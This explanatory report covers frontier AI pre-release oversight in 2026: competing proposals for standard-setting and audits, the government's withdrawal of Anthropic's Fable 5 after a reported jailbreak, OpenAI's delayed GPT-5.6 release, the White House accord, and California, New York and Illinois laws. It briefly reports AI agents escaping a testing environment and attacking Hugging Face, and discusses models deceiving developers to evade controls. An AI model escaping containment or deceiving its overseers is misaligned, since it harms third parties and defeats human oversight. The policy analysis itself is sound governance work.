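# Who checks frontier AI models before release, and who settles disputes over the result

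## What has to be checked before a frontier AI model is released?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The company that trains it, the developer, usually decides whether it is safe enough to release. According to an August commentary in Fortune (2026), the companies racing to build the most powerful models also evaluate their safety, decide which failures matter and choose what the public learns about them. Several developers and researchers now want a frontier model to meet an outside standard, a written safety requirement, before release.

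Most of the proposals say much less about what happens after a standard is set. In July 2026 the legal researcher Mark Thomas, in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), found rough agreement that a new industry body should set standards for models to meet before deployment. The proposals did not describe who would check compliance, or what would follow if a developer contested or defied a finding, meaning the checker's formal conclusion on whether a model or developer complies. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) would let a company respond to an auditor's findings before the audit report became final, but it gives no procedure for a company that still disagrees. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, does provide for court review, but its plan is for a government agency, not an industry body, and it offers lawmakers a range of options for enforcement.

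### Four separate jobs

A release check involves four jobs: writing the standard, testing the model against it, deciding whether the model may be released, and hearing any appeal from the developer. Different bodies can do these jobs, although people often speak of "the regulator" as if one body must do them all.

Suppose a developer finishes a model that scores high on tests of knowledge about dangerous pathogens. An industry body's standard says such a model may go on sale only if its safeguards withstand a week of attacks by experts. A private auditor runs the test, and the experts defeat the safeguards twice. A government agency reads the auditor's report and blocks the release. The developer complains to a court that the experts had a form of access that no customer would ever have. Four different bodies thus set the standard, test the model, decide on its release and hear the appeal.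 The developer accepts the standard and the agency's power to block the release, and disputes only the testing, so a court that looked only at whether the agency had acted within its powers would not address the complaint.

Proposals differ a good deal in how far they separate the jobs involved. Thomas would have technical staff design the tests and separate enforcement staff carry them out. A developer's first appeal would still go to the industry body's board, which approves the rules, but the developer could then appeal to a government agency and after that to a federal court. Anthropic would have the developer run its own tests and an independent evaluator review the developer's risk assessment. An agency would seek penalties or a ban, possibly only by suing.

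*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) named three building blocks for regulating frontier models, none of which was an appeals process: a process for setting standards, reporting rules that let regulators see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to ensure compliance.

### Four ways of assigning the jobs

Under pure self-regulation, developers do all four jobs themselves or choose who does them, and no government body can overrule the result. The United States keeps to this approach under the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary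 and set no date for the auditors to finish.

Supervised self-regulation gives the work to a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces rules for its members. A government agency can review or veto what the SRO does, and hears appeals against its decisions. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokerage firms must join and which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises.

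Under licensed private auditing, the government decides who may audit and to what standard, and private firms test the models. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes SB-813, a California bill under which developers could volunteer for verification by such a firm, called an independent verification organization (IVO), and gain some protection from liability in return. A stricter version, which its supporters call "regulatory markets", would bar developers from deploying a model without a licensed auditor's approval.

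Under direct regulation, a government agency sets the rules, carries out inspections and imposes penalties, and appeals normally go to the courts. Thomas calls the European Union's AI Act the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI this way. Even there, he says, private bodies composed mostly of industry participants write the technical standards.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, does not yet belong to any of these arrangements. It tests models and works on standards, but it is part of a standards institute with no regulatory role. Thomas wants to use CAISI's testing staff to form the supervisor of an AI SRO.

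### What each kind of check answers

Pre-release checks take several forms, and a model or company can pass one kind while failing another. An evaluation tests what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. An audit examines the developer, either along with the model or instead of it.

Developers usually begin by testing the model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own industry association. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes a "maximal capability evaluation" that testers run before safeguards are in place. They use further training, carefully written prompts and added software tools to find the upper limit of a harmful ability. They are supposed to have a particular adversary in mind, such as a thief who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but little computing power to retrain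 it. Developers use the result to decide which safeguards the model needs, so a high score does not count as a failure.

A safeguard evaluation comes afterwards, with the protections switched on, and measures what a user could still get out of the product. In some of these tests, evaluators look for any trick that defeats all the safeguards at once, known as a jailbreak. In others, they focus on one field and check, for instance, whether the model still gives useful help with creating a new pathogen. The Forum recommends repeating the tests whenever the developer changes the training data or the safeguards, adds a tool, or builds the model into a larger system, so a pass applies only to the version tested.

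Uplift studies estimate how much danger the model adds to what people can already do, which neither of the two tests above measures. The Forum describes them as controlled trials in which one group gets the model, another gets only web search, and both attempt steps in making a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of the added risk.

Developers' internal teams normally assess a model's capabilities first and its safeguards second. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outsiders can join at either stage to confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods or supply missing expertise.

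A procedural audit checks whether the developer followed its own published safety procedures. Google proposes an annual audit in which established audit firms would review a predefined set of documents. Before each major release, the developer would attest to the industry body that it had followed its framework and applied suitable testing standards. Between audits, a new model could therefore be released with only the developer's own assurance that it had complied. A company with undemanding procedures could also pass easily. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers' frameworks often set the level of unacceptable risk very high and describe protections vaguely, which leaves an outsider few specific claims to verify.

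A substantive audit measures the model and its safeguards against a standard set by someone other than the developer. Auditors use evaluations as evidence, but they also need a pass mark. If experts broke the safeguards twice in a week, for example, auditors would need a standard to decide whether that was too often. Google would require substantive audits once the industry body has adopted benchmarks and technical standards. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a similar sequence for model testing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would first share models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, then have to pass the assessment once it has proved reliable.

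Brundage and colleagues argue that even rigorous tests of a model are not enough to judge safety, because risk also comes from the surrounding software, the hardware and the way the company makes decisions. For example, a model that refuses every dangerous request can still be a risk if someone can steal its weights. In the audits they describe, auditors evaluate against standards, verify the developer's claims, and have access to non-public records and staff interviews.

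Checking a model at release may also be too late, because a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. Thomas would require even models meant only for internal use to pass safety evaluations. Google's attestation applies only when a company releases a materially new model.

### Which models and developers fall under the rules

Most rules so far identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the two common thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The four proposals set different thresholds and give different bodies the power to change them.

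| Proposal | Who is covered | Who can change the test |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Any organization maintaining a model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, plus case-by-case additions to catch evasion | The supervisor |
| Google | Companies that have developed a frontier model, with 10^26 FLOP as a placeholder | The national standards institute or the industry body, by writing a capability test |
| Anthropic | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that also have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | A government agency, after a review at least once a year |
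| Hassabis | Organizations whose models reach set benchmark scores | The standards body itself |

Compute is attractive as a measure because a developer knows the figure early, while a benchmark score has to wait until there is a model to test. Training runs take planning, and the EU's AI Act relies on this. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a provider should know before training ends that its model will cross the Act's 10^25 threshold.

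Compute is a crude measure of danger, though. The research group Epoch AI lists 33 models up to mid-2025 that it estimates at 10^25 FLOP or more. They include video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which have little obvious relevance to pathogens or hacking, and language models that newer ones overtook long ago. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove nearly all of these, but it would also remove many other models, including GPT-4.5. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have numerical estimates that high, and Epoch calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Many of the estimates are rough because developers do not publish the true figures, and Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models belong on the list. A regulator with the power to demand those figures would have less trouble determining which models exceed a threshold.

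A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 released models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, up from about 30 and 2 in April 2025. If the forecast is right, even the 10^26 threshold would soon cover far more than the handful of models Thomas has in mind.

Some dangerous models could fall below a compute threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes how a model gains ability after training, for example when its operator lets it reason for longer, samples many answers or connects it to tools and memory. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses such methods. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is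 called distillation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to get comparable abilities below a threshold. Ansari concludes that compute works as a pre-screen but is not enough on its own for a system of regulation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute can be a first filter but should not decide whether a risky activity goes ahead. Thomas and Google both treat the 10^26 threshold as temporary.

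Anthropic's money test exempts small companies and academic groups that train a large model, and it limits the number of covered developers as more of them gain access to compute. But a developer with little funding could release a dangerous model and have no obligations under the framework, however much compute it had used. Thomas would rather include startups. Members of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) have votes as well as duties, and taking part costs little compared with training a model that large.

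Benchmark scores, which Hassabis prefers, come closest to what the rules are meant to control. A threshold based on them could cover foreign and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and would exempt weaker models whatever their training cost. The choice of benchmarks matters because a specialized system could be dangerous in one field and score poorly overall, as Brundage and colleagues concede. They also define the frontier by general capability, but suggest separate thresholds for particular risks. If the qualifying score rises with the best models, a model can drop out of coverage without becoming any safer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the top open-weight model in October 2026 matched the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had 6–7 months earlier. A threshold that rose every few months could therefore exempt an open model with the same abilities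 that had brought a closed one under review.

Whoever sets the threshold also decides which companies pay for compliance and, in a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which ones vote. Thomas expects established developers to want a threshold that suits them, and so gives the decision to the supervisor. Hassabis would leave it to a standards body funded mostly by industry. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong in the high-risk class. Its provider has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office but may contest the classification, so a dispute can arise before anyone has tested the model.

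## Who checks frontier models now, and how have disputes been settled?

Developers don't need approval from any US federal agency to release a frontier model. Government staff test the models that developers agree to share. In June 2026, however, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public release of others. State and EU laws impose their own duties, but the White House and the Commerce Department handled both cases.

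### The June executive order and its framework

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order behind the current system of voluntary review. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design the review. They had to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The standards institute that houses CAISI has only a consulting role.

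A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, this period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although news reports usually describe it as 30 days before release.

The order's section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge an NSA designation. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of AI regulation, says Trump had scrapped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers relative to China.

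CAISI was already testing models by agreement. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has pre-deployment agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has done this with roughly 30 staff and about $30 million in total since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

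Officials went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Outsiders know about its contents from press reports and unnamed sources. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national-security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and a mixed group of officials will review them. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's employees have limited access to it. Open-weight models, including the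 Chinese ones that worry Washington most, appear to fall outside the framework.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a safety rulebook does not work if only the companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of R Street, who wants less regulation, called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. There is a reasonable case for keeping hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test. That reason is weaker for withholding the definitions or the procedure a company follows when it disagrees with the reviewers.

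### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In April Anthropic let only selected organizations use its Mythos model, because it considered the model's ability to find software flaws too dangerous for general release. On 9 June, a week after the executive order, it released Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work and Fable 5 to the public. Both new versions used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

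*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials the planned launch date several times and they had not objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total.

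Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to Axios. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the White House asked the NSA to help check the vulnerability, and that the NSA said Fable 5's guardrails could be removed.

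Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. According to a June report in Fortune (2026), senior officials described the export controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the officials' request. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials recall that Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to pulling the model. The accounts are compatible if officials took a request for more time as a refusal.

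In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

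Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fable 5 had stronger safeguards but stayed offline because it was meant for the general public. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

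Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that the company trained in between. The company says that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported. The classifier also wrongly flags ordinary coding requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported this correctly, the government's main AI testers did not share the alarm of the officials who had acted on the jailbreak.

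Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for tests. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The two sides settled without a published finding on whether the original safeguards had been adequate.

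### The evidence and the reasons

The government did not publish its evidence, and Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It had to infer the order's likely basis from a report it had seen, and it described the flaws Fable 5 had found as minor and already known. In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

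Sacks, by contrast, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who heads Luta Security, read the report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what any defender would ask. However, she had received the report from Anthropic. The public knows the NSA's view only through unnamed officials, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency examined only Amazon's technique or found something worse.

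The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks would get through. It aimed to limit each one to unlocking a single kind of behavior, and to make a universal jailbreak very hard to find. There was no written standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government could demand a withdrawal. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same things.

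Officials were worried about more than this jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the controls to fears that China could get hold of Mythos and copy it. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organizations that would receive Mythos, and the company later said it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan summarize Washington Post reporting that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

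An administration official also told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration so the government could strengthen its own defenses first. These are understandable reasons to delay a model with unusual hacking abilities. But fears about who had received Mythos are separate from a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and a better classifier would not address those fears.

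Some observers suspected a political motive. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and Anthropic was challenging that decision in court. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor, but argues that even a sound technical case should have gone through a structured process.

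### The legal basis and the route of appeal

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that a particular export now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, rather than particular customers as those letters do.

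The department did not publish the order, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, so it fits poorly with a ban on citizens of every country. The other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

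Another difficulty is that using a model may not be an export. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that foreign users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, or that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks.

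In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal framework plausible on its face, at least for the weights and some dangerous answers. A ban on all foreign use is harder to defend, and its justification would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards really were inadequate. Rozenshtein points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

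Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a license, but the application would go to the department that had imposed the restriction. The restriction would last "until further notice". Published accounts of the dispute mention no hearing before an independent official. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the order went beyond every statute that might support it, and that Congress must clearly authorize an executive decision of such importance. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No judge ruled on the government's legal authority or its evidence.

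The R Street Institute calls the directive the same preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier. The directive plainly reversed the order's policy, but the two can coexist legally. The order's disclaimer of licensing authority applied only to its own section on frontier models, and the order left other departments' existing powers intact. Its promise of voluntary review therefore does not protect developers from export controls.

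Rasser mainly objects that a competitor's private report, passed to a cabinet secretary, set off a worldwide shutdown with no independent validation or public written record. The shutdown also hurt foreign governments. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many close allies were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

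### OpenAI's delayed release

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House offices responsible for national cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next models, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

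OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview to around 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The company wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part, according to the announcement quoted in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026). Press accounts describe stronger control. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance before getting access.

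The administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). The criteria for approving customers were unclear. OpenAI said it did not want such previews to become the norm, The Free Press Journal reported.

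The public release came on 9 July, after OpenAI said it had received a green light from US government leaders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials, and said the company had made many changes during the talks, according to a July report in Fortune (2026). OpenAI had no order to challenge and was free in principle to refuse the government's request. But the request came about two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's models. A person familiar with the Fable 5 order had predicted to Axios that, after that order, companies would not dare to defy the White House.

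In August Americans for Responsible Innovation went further, claiming in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The two well-documented cases support the complaint about criteria more clearly than the claim that this happened "regularly", since one was a withdrawal after release and the other a delay of about two weeks.

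### The White House accord

The administration then took a different approach and asked developers to set up their own checks. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although Amazon's report had set off the Fable 5 dispute and Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

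*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord calls for four layers of control. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted dates for each layer.

| Layer | What it should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
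| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

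The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

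The published terms require the auditor to be independent but do not require a license, particular expertise or a minimum level of access to the model. An accounting firm that reviews documents and a laboratory that attacks safeguards could both qualify. The company hires its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest.

The audit standard is also uncertain. An auditor has to judge whether a company's own controls work. The minimum internal standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor, so a company may have to choose its auditor before settling what the auditor will measure.

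Reports go to the committee of the company's board. The reported terms do not require the company to send these reports to the government or the public, or to finish an audit before releasing a model. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report on the December meeting published in The Jerusalem Post, says the White House described the auditor's job as monitoring model safety and did not mention approving releases.

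If a company rejects its auditor's conclusion, the board committee has the last word under the accord. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes identified problems, but the accord names no outside body that could decide whether a problem is real. The government's task force may not be neutral in such a dispute. Its members are political appointees, and one vice chair, Stan notes, is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who publicly called Amodei a liar during the military contract dispute.

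The task force may still propose something firmer. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to address how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of and accountability for models. The 120 days end in mid-February, after all the accord's deadlines have passed. The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline, so the administration would have to put pressure on a late company by other means, such as the private requests and export controls it used in June.

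## What do the laws already passed require?

The White House accord is voluntary, but developers have legal duties under the EU's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois. These four laws mostly require developers to assess their own models, disclose the results and follow the safety procedures they have adopted. None requires a regulator's approval before a developer releases a model.

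The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

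### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", its written procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the developer uses to recognize a dangerous capability, the protections it then applies, and its security for unreleased model weights. The developer chooses the procedures but must follow them. It can change them, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

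The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results in the report, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. In the earlier example, where experts broke the model's safeguards twice in a week, the developer would have to summarize its risk assessment, but it could release the model the same day it published the summary, unless its own framework prohibited that.

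The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, but the developer does not have to hire one, and no outsider has to verify any of this. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These reports and summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Employees who work on critical safety risks have legal protection if they report a violation to the Attorney General, so the state may learn things that a published report leaves out.

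Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, which is limited to $1 million per violation. A developer can be liable for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. A false statement made in good faith is excused if it was reasonable at the time. A developer that denies a violation makes its case in court after the Attorney General sues.

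The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53. The first complaint, reported in February by Nolan (2026), was about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, according to Fortune (2026). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires very little, since a developer can choose its own safety plan and only has to follow it and be truthful about it. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law. In September the group complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including assessments of "loss of control", according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). The group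 cannot take either complaint to court under SB 53's penalty clause, and the law gives OpenAI no procedure for proving that it complied.

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, the California Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit over the attack in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of their escape. The caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 may still matter, because unfair-competition claims can rest on a breach of another statute. But the state is also asking for an injunction, and SB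 53's own enforcement clause provides only for civil penalties.

SB 53's reporting rules also don't clearly cover the attack. Most incidents that a developer must report involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody would probably be reportable only if it met that description. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

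### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, published by the New York State Senate as *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is closely modeled on SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and issue a transparency report by the time they release a model, but they do not need an outside audit.

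New York assigns oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The office can also make rules, including ones that require further reporting or publication, so it could make developers disclose more about their tests without a new statute.

From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and contains nothing about the model's safety. The act does not let the office refuse a statement because it considers a model dangerous, so the requirement does not work as a safety license. If a developer fails to file or gives false information, the office can fine it $1,000 a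 day after notice and a hearing. The act provides no similar hearing for a dispute about safety.

Under New York's RAISE Act, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the safety duties and up to $3 million for each later one. The act expressly bars private citizens from suing. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois's law has the same bar, while California's has no comparable wording and lets employees sue over retaliation. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the state's office will depend more on what developers choose to put in their reports.

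### Illinois's SB 315 and its audit clause

SB 315 became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Much of it resembles the California and New York laws, including the transparency report and New York's disclosure statement, penalties and 72-hour deadline, but it is the only one of the three to require independent audits. The act comes into force in January 2027, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The duty to have a published framework also begins in January 2028.

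The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who does not need a license or the state's approval. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including by having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. They must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

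Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The clause does not mention staff interviews or access to the model for testing. It is doubtful that "materials" covers running the model, though an auditor could argue that doing so is reasonably necessary.

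The audit is mainly procedural because it covers the developer's compliance with the act. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also list the participants, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. If a framework permits the release of a model whose safeguards fail twice a week, an auditor can confirm that the developer followed the framework without deciding whether the model was safe.

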